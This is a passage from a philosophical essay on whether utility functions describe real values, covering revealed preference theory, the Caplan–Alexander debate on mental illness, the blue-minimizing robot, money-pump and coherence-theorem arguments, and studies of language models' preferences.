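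Experiments can sometimes help distinguish a biased person from an unbiased one. Suppose Ruth has confirmation bias, so she overlooks a bad visit to a café more easily the better she expects the café to be. We could arrange for all her visits to her favourite café to go badly for a while. An unbiased person would eventually stop going, but Ruth would probably continue if she was confident enough in the café at the start. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of bad visits can distinguish the two as reliably as we like. The method can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on what she expects. For example, if she always notices when a visit is bad, she will learn to avoid the café just as an unbiased person would.

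This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the test works only if we already know that Ruth is one of the two types. She might also keep going there because she likes the owner and doesn't mind bad coffee.

### Preferences, constraints and mental illness

We can also be wrong about what options a person had. Skalse and Abate mention work by Rachel Freedman and others showing that this error is sometimes catastrophic for inferring values. If Sam can't stop buying cigarettes, his purchases are little evidence that he would rather smoke than quit, but they seem to be much better evidence if he can stop and doesn't.

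The economist Bryan Caplan and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander have debated this question in relation to mental illness. In *The economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) argues that most mental illnesses are best understood as extreme preferences. He relies on economists' distinction between constraints and preferences. One person doesn't buy a Ferrari because they can't afford it, and another because they don't want it. Caplan thinks a paralysed person who doesn't walk is like the first, and an alcoholic who doesn't stop drinking is like the second.

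To decide unclear cases, Caplan proposes a "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If changing someone's incentives changes what they do, they were able to act differently all along and preferred not to. An example on Econlib compares a diabetic, who couldn't correct their insulin levels by willpower even at gunpoint, with someone with an overeating disorder, who could put down a doughnut. Caplan thinks heavy drinkers could also stop if given a strong enough incentive. In his view, they mostly prefer drinking to their careers and families, and say they regret it because this protects them from blame.

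Alexander (2015), in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, compares a woman who has depression and ADHD with an executive who has flu. Both miss work, can't concentrate and spend their evenings in bed, and both wish they could do more. Alexander sees nothing in their behaviour to justify saying, as Caplan would, that the woman has unusual preferences and the executive has a constraint. He also describes an alcoholic who goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years and then binges after a terrible day. The three years of meetings are hard to explain if the man simply prefers drinking.

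In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* (2020), Caplan replies that flu affects both ability and desire. When he is ill, he can't lift as much weight and doesn't feel like lifting. He accepts that people feel remorse and often wish they had different preferences, but denies that this makes their preferences a disease. Alexander had pointed out that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients come voluntarily. Caplan asks whether it would make any difference if they said they were tired of their "self-destructive preferences" and wanted help with them.

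Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, replies that a test that counts behaviour as a preference if a threat would change it would turn many physical illnesses into preferences. When he had shingles, he scratched himself constantly but would have stopped if someone had threatened to shoot him, and nobody concludes from this that people with shingles just enjoy scratching. Similarly, someone with a migraine could go to a loud party if forced at gunpoint.

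He proposes distinguishing "goals", which are preferences people want to have, from "urges", which they would rather not have. On his model, the brain compares the strengths of a person's preferences and acts on the strongest. A woman wants to go to her child's wedding with a strength of 100, but a migraine gives her an urge of 200 to stay in her room, so she misses the wedding. If someone threatened to kill her unless she went, her fear of death would add 9,999 to her preference for going, and she would go. In another example, a man's urge to drink has a strength of 200 and his goal of staying sober has a strength of 100. A drug reduces the urge to 180. A new group of friends, therapy, a warning from his boss, a $20,000 bet on his own sobriety and a book by Ainslie together raise the goal to 190, so he stops drinking.

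Alexander says the model isn't literally true, but it shows what is wrong with the test. The woman would go to the wedding at gunpoint whether the 200 was an urge or a goal, so her going shows only that it was less than 9,999. The test can refute a drinker who says that stopping is literally impossible, because it can show that a person was physically able to act differently, but it can't show that drinking serves the drinker's values.

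But Alexander's numbers don't show the opposite either, because Caplan could accept all of them and still say that the woman preferred to stay at home. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Caplan would put the 200 in her reward function and Alexander would put it in her planner, but both would predict the same behaviour. Alexander calls the 200 an urge because she would rather not have it, so he is assuming that people's attitudes to their own preferences are a better guide to their values than their behaviour is.

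I find that assumption more plausible than Caplan's for most of these cases. The woman misses a wedding she had looked forward to for years and is miserable about it, which would be odd if she had got what she most wanted. Caplan reasonably objects that if people were really divided against themselves, stickK, a website that helps people commit to their goals, would be a huge company instead of a tiny one. But people who don't expect to give in won't pay for help in advance, and people who do expect to may prefer a clinic or Alcoholics Anonymous.

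In 2023 Caplan argued that Alexander had to accept either that mental illnesses are just preferences or that homosexuality is a mental illness. He added that no preference is a disease, however strange or harmful. Alexander replies in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* that whether to call something a disease always depends partly on values, even for cancer, where almost everyone agrees. He then gives several arguments against dividing everything into preferences and constraints.

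Alexander points out that people with migraines needn't have unusual preferences. Like everyone else, they want to avoid terrible pain, but they have to avoid bright lights to do it. The migraine is therefore part of the person's situation, not part of the reward function or the planner. We miss this if we look only at behaviour, because we can't see the pain. Alexander thinks depression is similar, because low energy and misery make ordinary activities much harder.

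He also argues that there is no sharp line between preferences and constraints. He can normally run about 5 kilometres. If a demon threatened to kill him, he might manage 6 or 7. With even higher stakes he might reach 7.1, then collapse before 7.2. By Caplan's test, he preferred not to run 7.1 kilometres but was unable to run 7.2. It seems more accurate to say that running became steadily harder until no incentive was enough. If so, it is more useful to ask how hard it would have been for someone to do otherwise than whether they could have.

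Finally, Alexander considers people who fail the test. Someone with psychosis may keep attacking the police after they threaten to shoot, because he thinks he is invincible. Caplan could say that the man prefers attacking the police to staying alive, but then no behaviour would count against the theory. Caplan's original test allowed for exceptions, since he said only that failing it makes a constraint very likely. As with Alice's poker hand, we can explain the act by an unusual desire or an unusual belief, but a false belief is the more natural explanation here because the man says he is invincible.

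Alexander's rule has difficulties too. Caplan asked whether gay teenagers are ill if they would take a pill to become straight, as he thinks most would. Alexander had already raised a similar problem in 2020, about gay people in traditional religious communities who would rather be straight. By Alexander's definition their desires are urges, but he doesn't want to call those desires a disease. In a later post, *Contra Kirkegaard On Evolutionary Definitions Of Mental Illness*, he accepts that illness and preference are hard to separate in a few cases, and settles one of them by an explicit value judgement.

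Whether to call a desire a disease and whether it is part of what a person values are different questions, but the example matters for both. A teenager may want the pill only because of how other people would treat him. We could ask whether he would still want it if he lived somewhere that nobody minded. We could also ask whether Sam would still want to quit if nobody knew that he smoked and cigarettes did him no harm. If he wouldn't, his wish to quit could still be sincere, since cigarettes do harm him. To decide which of these imagined changes matter, we need a view of which reasons for wanting something are Sam's own.

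## When is a utility function a fact about a person and not only a summary of choices?

Asking what someone would do in other circumstances also helps with the more basic question of whether a goal we ascribe to them describes anything in them. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a little, sweeps its camera around, fires at any part of the picture that is blue enough, and moves on. Anyone who watched it for a while would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue things.

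Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. A robot that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector, but this one shoots at the hologram every time it enters the room. Giving the robot human-level intelligence and teaching it how projectors work makes no difference, so a false belief doesn't explain its behaviour. If someone covers its camera with a colour-reversing lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot doesn't resist, and then shoots at yellow things. Alexander calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

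He also imagines that the intelligent robot can learn about itself only by watching what it does. It might decide that it was on a mission against blue things, and feel ashamed when it started shooting at yellow ones. If Carruthers is right, people often explain their own habits in a similar way.

The example suggests a test for claims about someone's actual values. According to *Conditional revealed preference*, such a claim should predict what the person would do in substantially different situations, such as having different information or expecting other people to behave differently. A summary of past choices can be perfectly accurate without predicting this.

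### Did we just get the goal wrong?

Someone could object that the robot has a goal and we misdescribed it. Alexander considers the more complicated goal of reducing whatever the robot's current visual system represents as blue, with an exception for holograms. He compares this to overfitting, where someone keeps bending a curve until it passes through every point. That is a good reply to a description that gains an exception each time the robot surprises us. But "it wants to fire at whatever looks blue" is short and fits both the hologram and the lens, so we need another reason to reject it.

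We can find one by considering other ways to reach the goal. If the robot wanted to fire at blue-looking things, it might look for them or paint things blue. If it wanted to see less blue, it could turn its camera away or, as a commenter on Alexander's post suggested about a similar robot, find a mirror and destroy its own camera. Alexander's robot would do none of this. We can predict its behaviour perfectly from its program, which makes it fire when its camera registers enough blue, and we predict nothing more by adding that the robot wants to do so.

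The objection is more reasonable when applied to people, because our first guess about a person's goal is often too crude. Suppose Ruth rings the same friend every Sunday, and we think she wants to hear the friend's news. One Sunday the friend is away, and Ruth rings her mother instead. We should conclude that she wants company, not that she has no goal. We can test this new description because it predicts that she will be less likely to ring anyone when she has a visitor. If she rings her friend anyway, we can revise the description again, but the revised version should predict something besides the calls that led us to revise it.

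Another commenter, Wei Dai, raised a harder case, a robot that behaves just like Alexander's but chooses its actions by their expected consequences. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and has a utility function in its program that gives blue cells negative value. This robot would also shoot at the hologram. Its utility function is defined over a grid of coloured cells, and the world isn't such a grid. So when the robot fails our test, we can't conclude that it has no goal, because it may have a goal that only makes sense within a very poor model of the world.

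Another commenter replied that we can ask people what they want. Someone who found that their picture of the world was badly wrong might say they weren't sure what they wanted and would like to defer to a wiser version of themselves. But someone else imagined a robot that gives this kind of thoughtful answer and goes straight back to shooting at blue. So asking helps only if we have some reason to think the answer is connected to what the speaker does or would do.

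### Utility as a summary of choices

Alexander assumes that maximising a utility function differs from merely behaving in a way that resembles it. Many economists see no such difference in the case of preferences. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, calls this view a narrow kind of behaviourism, which applies only to the word "preference" as economists use it in their work. An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind.

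Critics usually make two objections to the view that a preference is just a pattern of choices. One is that we can't infer a person's preferences from their choices without knowing what they believe. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly thinks it is closed. The other is that a pattern of choices can't explain those same choices, because nothing causes itself.

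Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) replies to the objection about beliefs. Thoma accepts that economists need to know something about what people believe, but only to describe their options. We could say that Tony chose from the restaurants he thought were open, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks Pizza Vesuvio. According to Beck, Thoma would include a feature in the description of an option whenever believing the option has it would change what the person chose, whatever the reason for the change.

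Beck objects that the features we include will be exactly the ones the person's preferences respond to, so Thoma is relying on facts about motives without calling them that. This doesn't seem to follow. We can find out which features change Tony's choice without knowing how they do it, just as we can find out which switch turns on a lamp without knowing anything about the wiring.

Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* gives the most interesting argument for behaviourism, addressed to people who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, we need options like "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting", which also specify every other circumstance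 that would change her mind. But on a quiet morning she may only think that she likes coffee, and she doesn't seem to have a separate attitude towards coffee on days without meetings. If so, the preferences a utility function represents are much more detailed than people's actual desires.

Vredenburgh has answered the objection about causes in two ways. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019) proposes that we can explain choices by unifying them under one pattern, without naming a cause. *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2024) argues that behavioural preferences can also explain causally in some conditions, such as when many different inner processes would lead to the same behaviour, or when the environment is an important part of the cause. For example, if drivers buy less petrol after a price rise, we may not need to know how each of them decided to buy less.

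To show what behaviourists miss, Beck supposes that we observe Thoma's coffee drinker only on quiet days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would then fit every choice we had seen. It would be a good summary of those choices, but it would be wrong about the process behind them. Before a meeting, that process would lead her to drink tea, so a meeting would reveal the error, much as the hologram does in Alexander's example.

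This objection works against someone who identifies preferences with the choices a person has already made. But behaviourists who also count the choices the person would make can agree that the function is wrong. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks this concedes the main point. If the woman would choose tea when she believed she had a meeting, she already has a disposition that depends on her beliefs, and Hausman counts such a disposition as a mental preference.

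### Utility as a description of states of mind

In Hausman's view, preferences are "total subjective comparative evaluations", meaning that a person's preference ranks one thing over another, taking into account everything they consider relevant. He argues that economists need preferences of this kind because people have preferences about things they can't choose. Ruth's vote depends on who she wants to win, but she doesn't choose the winner. A chess player chooses a move partly by how much she would like the positions her opponent could then bring about. If preferences were only choices, neither would have preferences about these outcomes, and we couldn't use such preferences to explain what they do.

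Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons. Nobody observes an electron directly, but physicists believe in electrons because they explain what we do observe. If preferences are similar, choices are only one kind of evidence for them, along with what people say and what happens in their brains.

Thoma's coffee drinker is a problem for this view because she doesn't seem to have such detailed preferences. Beck suggests that her preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if she is aware of only part of it. This is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. It answers Thoma's objection, but it may make preferences too easy to have, since Alexander's robot also has a mechanism that produces everything it does. To avoid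 saying that the robot prefers a world with less blue, we need to require more of the mechanism, for example that it represents the outcomes it is choosing between.

Hausman accepts that nobody has a complete ranking of everything. To form one, a person would have to weigh every consideration they care about for every possible state of the world. He treats completeness as an idealisation that can work well for a small set of options, such as the cars on a buyer's shortlist. If he is right, a utility function may be a fact about the buyer when it covers five cars, but not when it covers everything that could happen to them.

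### Utility as the best interpretation

The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each defended a version of a view often called interpretivism. They thought that a person has, roughly, the beliefs and desires that we would ascribe in the best overall interpretation of what that person says and does. The best interpretation has to fit the person's behaviour and present the person as reasonably sensible.

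Davidson emphasised that we can't discover someone's values first and their beliefs afterwards, because each affects how we interpret the other. In a 1974 passage quoted in the lecture slides *What are preferences*, he describes subjective values and probabilities as "interrelated constructs of decision theory" and proposes treating beliefs and the meanings of words in the same way.

Lewis was more explicit about which interpretations to rule out. In 1983 he compared two basic desires we might attribute to people. One is a desire for long life. The other is a desire for long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. Someone born on a Tuesday might behave the same way with either desire, but Lewis argued that we should assume the first because it is a far more natural thing to want. We could use the same principle to reject Shah's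 recipe for utility functions, which makes Ruth value whatever she happens to do at each moment.

Dennett's test is whether we can predict something more easily by treating it as a rational agent. In one of his examples, the designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. Nothing in the rival program stated this goal, but the remark helped predict how it would play. If Dennett is right, a person could also have a goal that isn't stored anywhere in their brain. We might say that Alexander's robot roughly has the goal of removing blue, since we can predict its behaviour that way until it meets a projector or a lens.

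Interpretivism fits how we usually learn what our friends want, but it has trouble with people whose preferences are disorderly. Hattiangadi and Stefansson point out that Davidson's and Lewis's approach gives a central role to theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which derive utilities from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. One problem they raise is that even perfectly rational people might not come close to satisfying those axioms. We could still look for the utility function that fits a person best, but several might fit about equally well. We would then have to choose between them using our own ideas of what is sensible to want.

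### When two functions fit equally well

The three views disagree most clearly when two interpretations fit all of a person's choices. Suppose we offer Ruth many bets on tomorrow's weather. Each pays £x if it rains and £y if it stays dry, and she always chooses as if such a bet were worth 0.6x + 0.4y. There are at least two explanations:

- She thinks the chance of rain is 60%, and a pound is worth 1 to her in any weather.
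- She thinks the chance of rain is 50%, but a pound is worth 1.2 to her if it rains, because she will need taxis, and only 0.8 if it stays dry. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 1.2x + 0.5 × 0.8y, which is also 0.6x + 0.4y.

We could not learn which explanation is right from more bets of this kind. A behaviourist would say that both explanations describe the same preferences between bets, so we can use whichever is more convenient. A mentalist would say that at most one is true, and that we should look for other evidence, perhaps by asking Ruth how likely she thinks rain is. An interpretivist would consider what else we know about her. If she has just seen a forecast that gives a 60% chance of rain, the first explanation makes better sense of her. If nothing else favours either explanation, there may be no fact about which is right. Dennett accepted that two interpretations of a person could differ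 substantially without any deeper fact to decide between them.

The mentalist's answer seems the most plausible here, because Ruth probably has some idea of how likely rain is. The interpretivist's answer is more plausible for the woman who can't decide whether she would rather be a vet or a violinist. We could write one utility function that ranks being a vet slightly higher and another that ranks being a violinist slightly higher, and there may be nothing in her mind that makes either correct.

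We considered an account on which Sam hates everything he pursues and always does what he values least. A mentalist can say that this account is false, and an interpretivist can reject it because it portrays him as absurd. A behaviourist can say only that it predicts the same choices as the ordinary account.

### Value signals in the brain

If utilities are real states of mind, we might hope to find them in the brain. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded the activity of single neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. They used each monkey's choices to work out how much of one juice it would trade for the other. For example, if a monkey was equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape was worth three of apple.

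Some neurons responded to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others to which juice the monkey chose. A third group responded to the value of the chosen drink, whichever juice it was, so in this example they would fire about equally for one drop of grape and three drops of apple. These responses didn't depend on where the juices appeared on the screen or which way the monkey had to look to choose one. The monkeys therefore seemed to compare the juices on a common scale, like that of a utility function.

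Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against this interpretation in 2021. The value of a drink correlates with many other things, such as how closely a monkey is paying attention and how ready it is to act. Experimenters also calculate the values from the monkey's choices, so they can expect to find neurons that correlate with those values however the monkey chooses. It might compare the options one feature at a time, or follow a simple rule. It might also repeat actions that led to good results before, without ever working out what those results are worth.

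Later experiments provide some evidence that these neurons help produce choices. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and others stimulated the same area with a weak electric current, and the monkeys' choices shifted as if the current had raised the value of a particular offer. A stronger current made their choices more erratic. These results make it less likely that the neurons merely reflect attention or excitement. But the current might have strengthened a tendency to choose a certain juice without changing how much the monkey valued it.

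The tests of habit give another reason to doubt that learned tendencies are the whole explanation. The moderately trained rats that pressed a lever less once they had stopped liking the food must have been using some information about how good the food was to them then. But using that information doesn't require a single scale for everything they want.

The signals also don't look like fixed utilities. In 2009 Padoa-Schioppa found that these neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same amount of juice produces a weaker response when larger amounts are also available that day. Other parts of the brain might correct for this, much as we convert between temperature scales. Still, these recordings could show at most that a thirsty monkey compares a few drinks on a common scale. We would need very different evidence to show that a person's brain compares rest, company and literacy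 in the same way.

### Predicting thousands of gambles

Another approach is to compare how well different kinds of theory predict people's choices. In a 2021 study of more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, Joshua Peterson and others trained neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, to predict how often people would choose each gamble. Some networks had to calculate expected utilities, but could use whichever utility function best fit people's choices. Others could also give extra weight to small or large probabilities. A less restricted type could assign any value to a gamble, as long as that value didn't depend on the alternative. The least restricted type could use information about both gambles together.

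Given enough data, the least restricted networks predicted best. Peterson and his colleagues then built a simpler model that did almost as well. In this model, people use different utility functions and weigh probabilities differently depending on which two gambles they are comparing. If Ruth chose like this, how much she valued a gamble would depend on the other gamble on offer, and no single utility function over gambles would fit her choices.

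But the study predicted the choices of groups, with about fifteen people facing each pair. A group can have inconsistent preferences even if everyone in it is consistent, as with the majority of Ruth's three drives. The results are therefore better evidence about how to predict a group's choices than about whether each person has a utility function.

Tobias Thomas and others reanalysed the data in 2024 and found that, even when one gamble was clearly better than the other, people's choices were closer to 50–50 than in a laboratory study. This suggests that the people in Peterson's study, who took part online, chose more randomly. When Thomas and his colleagues added random error to a network trained on the laboratory data, it predicted the online choices better than any other model that hadn't been trained on them. So part of what the original networks learned was probably how carelessly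 people answered.

In 2025, Ori Plonsky and others reported that a model combining machine learning with a psychological theory predicted choices more accurately than networks trained on large amounts of data. The model also worked well in experiments unlike those it had learned from. According to the theory, people are sensitive to a gamble's average payoff, but they also imagine a few possible outcomes and are drawn to the option that does well in those cases.

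This is the kind of success in new conditions that we asked for in the robot example. But the theory mainly describes how people choose, not what they want. Someone who imagines a few outcomes and picks the gamble that usually comes out ahead may want only money and be using a quick method to get it. So accurate prediction in new conditions isn't enough to show that a utility function describes a person's values. The parts of the model that make the predictions must also represent what the person is trying to achieve, and we can't tell whether they do from the model's accuracy alone.

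### A good fit without a motive

Language models are an unusually clear example of this gap. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities. Utility functions fitted to some of these choices predicted the others with an average accuracy of 0.944. The models then did essays and other writing tasks, and were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was the best. Work done for an outcome that a model had ranked highly beat work done for one it had ranked low only 51.2% of the time, about what we would expect by chance. Urging the models to make an effort produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so they were able to improve. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they weren't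 ignoring the promises altogether. The utility functions summarised the models' choices between outcomes very well, but didn't identify anything the models would work harder to get.

The fit may also be less impressive than it looks. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and others reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models are more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took some of the same outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared these with other outcomes. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it. On average, this held in only 59.5% of cases, and larger models were not reliably better. The test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*,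 found that models ranked investments consistently, but that changing the order of the options could change how strongly they preferred one. For some models, the researchers could read this directly from the internal scores that determine the choice, which nobody can do with Ruth. On the other hand, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. These preferences affect at least which tasks the models choose to do, but the experiment didn't test whether a model would work harder to get a task it liked.

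## Do people become more coherent, and where would the coherence come from?

Someone who doesn't start out with a utility function might still acquire one, because inconsistent preferences can lead to losses. The usual illustration is the money pump, a series of trades that a person finds acceptable individually but that together are certain to leave them worse off.

Suppose Ruth follows the majority of her three drives, so she prefers running to staying at home, staying at home to a party, and a party to running. A trader deals in passes to a running track, films to watch at home, and party tickets. Ruth will pay £1 to swap any of these for one she prefers. She starts with a film and £20.

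1. She pays £1 to swap the film for a track pass, which leaves her with £19.
2. She pays £1 to swap the pass for a party ticket, which leaves her with £18.
3. She pays £1 to swap the ticket for the film, which leaves her with £17.

Ruth now has the same film and £3 less. After six rounds she would have £2 left. She would rather have the film and £20 than the film and £2, so she would have done badly by her own standards. The argument is attractive because it seems to show that circular preferences are a defect without assuming anything about what people ought to want.

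But the trader can exploit Ruth only if she cares enough about each swap to pay for it and keeps her preferences after she notices where her money is going. She must also get nothing out of the trading itself. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't wasted their money, because they wanted the trip.

The pump also works only if Ruth fails to look ahead. Suppose she knows that the trader will make these three offers once, and that trading stops if she refuses one. She can see that she would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave her with the film. She prefers the track pass to the film, so she refuses the second offer and goes home with the pass, having paid £1 for it. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for people who look ahead, and Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives one for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's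 axioms.

This pump also doesn't work on someone who can't compare the goods. If Ruth had no preference between the party ticket and the film, she would have no reason to pay for the third swap. So even if the pump gives her a good reason to avoid cycles, it doesn't give her a reason to rank everything.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety have often cited theorems for the stronger claim that anyone who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a respect the person cares about, and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) goes through the cited theorems and argues that none of them implies the claim.

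Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences expected utility can represent, but neither it nor Savage's theorem involves losses. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they apply to people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, and they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the person's preferences are complete and transitive.

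Thornley concentrates on completeness. The best-known attempt to pump someone with gaps in their preferences uses two trades. Suppose each of Ruth's drives has a veto, so that she prefers a sunny run to an ordinary one but has no preference between either run and staying at home. If she has planned a sunny run and someone offers her a night at home instead, she might accept, since she doesn't prefer the run. If they then offer her an ordinary run in place of the night at home, she might accept again and end up with an ordinary run when she could have had a sunny one.

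But her preferences don't require her to accept both offers. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the sunny run, she refuses the ordinary one and stays at home.

If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming, this policy never makes her act against a preference. For it to do so, she would have to face one option that is worse than the sunny run and another that she likes even less, and the policy would have to make her choose the second. By transitivity, both options would be worse than the sunny run, so she would have kept the sunny run if she had seen this choice coming.

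People forget what they have turned down and rarely know what someone will offer next, so Ruth might still drift from sunny runs to ordinary ones. Thornley would blame that on her memory or foresight, not on the gaps in her preferences, which seems fair. The policy also won't secure the gains Ruth's drives could make by trading with each other, though missing those gains is different from being pumped.

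Shah replied in the comments that theorems of this kind clearly exist, and proved a small one. Let A(x, y) be the most a person would pay to switch from x to y, which is negative if someone would have to pay them to switch. Suppose these amounts never add up to more than zero over a series of switches that ends where it began. Then if the person would pay to switch from x to y and from y to z, someone would have to pay them to switch from z back to x. Otherwise the three amounts would add up to more than zero, as Ruth's do, with a total of £3.

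As Shah points out, this theorem relies on assumptions. The person is assumed to have a price for every switch, so their preferences have no gaps, and the prices never change. We might also ask why a money pump matters if nobody is around to run it. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out cycles. Shah then agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, although he found the definition "pretty weird" and thought a summary in English needn't list every assumption.

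By the end they agreed about the mathematics, and Thornley's point matters most here. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't work against someone whose preferences have gaps. Another commenter on Thornley's post objected that critics need a more compelling argument against completeness. But we already have apparent examples of gaps in people's preferences, such as the woman who can't decide whether she would rather be a vet or a violinist.

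*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, an April 2026 post based on joint work with Jingni Yang, finds that even someone who satisfies all of Savage's axioms can be indifferent between an option and another that is better whatever happens.

Suppose someone picks a positive whole number, and Ruth can have either £10 or £10 plus a bonus of £1 divided by that number. The second option always pays more. But when the possibilities form an endless list, Savage's axioms require each one to have probability zero. (The probabilities don't have to add up across infinitely many possibilities, so the chance of getting some number can still be one.) The first thousand numbers therefore have a total probability of zero, and after those the bonus is less than a tenth of a penny. The same reasoning applies to the first million numbers, or any larger finite number, and the remaining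 bonus keeps shrinking towards zero. So the bonus adds nothing to Ruth's expected utility, and the two options tie.

The post calls this a tie and "not a money pump", since Ruth never prefers the worse option. The problem also disappears if an option can have only finitely many different prizes, or if we require probabilities to add up over infinite lists. The second fix means giving up Savage's assumption that every set of possibilities has a probability. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) reaches a similar result and notes that we could also add an axiom that forbids such ties. Real bonuses come in whole pennies, so the problem doesn't affect Ruth in practice. But it does mean that Savage's axioms alone don't provide the protection people have claimed for them.

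Even if a theorem did show that people become coherent, we might not learn much from it about what goes on in a person's head. A contributor to an August 2026 discussion of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* pointed out that such arguments concern how we can model someone's behaviour. They don't require the person to decide by writing down utilities and calculating.

### A push towards coherence

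Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that inconsistency is wasteful, so there is some pressure to reduce it, even if no theorem guarantees that anyone will. People may notice the waste and change. The process that produced them, such as evolution or training, may favour less wasteful versions, and consistent people may outcompete inconsistent ones.

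As Shah's recipe showed, any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace replies that the pressure to become more coherent depends on what is going on inside. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same, but the second is much more likely to drive off eventually.

In another example, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount on the condition that the owner goes only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 instead of $5 and still can't use the morning classes. An assistant that only liked saying yes would have no reason to regret this. But if it wanted its owner to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighed these aims differently in each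 comparison, it would have a reason to change how it weighs them.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. She notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't been enough to make humans coherent, as their choices in Allais's draw show, and that a bit of hypocrisy may even help social animals. The Dutch experiment gives another reason for doubt, since younger adults made slightly more consistent choices than older ones, and we would expect the opposite if people steadily became more consistent over a lifetime. But that comparison is between different people, and older people may have found the task harder for other reasons. People can also avoid losing money without becoming coherent. Ruth, for example, could keep her circular preferences and avoid further losses by no longer dealing with the trader.

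Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection, that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser of expected utility. If we define it by behaviour, everyone qualifies. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but says she isn't sure when something inside a creature counts as one. She tentatively suggests that it should tend to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a claim about behaviour.

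Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Someone replied that such theorems would be a great advance if doctors could use them to decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that they might help with that, but thought they would mislead anyone trying to build an artificial liver, because that requires knowing about cells and tissues.

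I think Ngo's objection weakens Grace's argument without defeating it. We can recognise a conflict in Ruth when she plans a run and then resents herself for sitting down, even if we can't define a preference exactly. But the people in Grace's cars already have wants of their own, and it is much less clear which parts of Ruth correspond to them. Until we know that, we can't say what a fully coherent Ruth would be like, or whether a particular change brings her closer to being coherent.

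### Do people correct their violations?

Savage himself made the popular choices in Allais's draw. After thinking about it, he changed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same.

The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw a set of rules and said whether they wanted each rule to determine a choice for them. For example, if a participant chose A over B and B over C, the transitivity rule would give them A rather than C. They then made their own choices between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

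About 85% of participants accepted each of the six standard axioms. Only about 10% accepted the opposite rules, such as choosing C over A in the example, so people weren't just agreeing to everything. But those who accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who didn't. In the 468 cases where someone had broken an axiom they had accepted, they:

- changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47%
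- dropped the axiom and kept their choices in 13%
- left the conflict alone in 37%
- did something else in 3%

These averages cover large differences between axioms. People changed their choices in 66% of transitivity violations but only 34% of independence violations. For independence, they dropped the axiom in 16% of violations and left the conflict alone in 47%. Some people were probably tired or hadn't understood the conflict.

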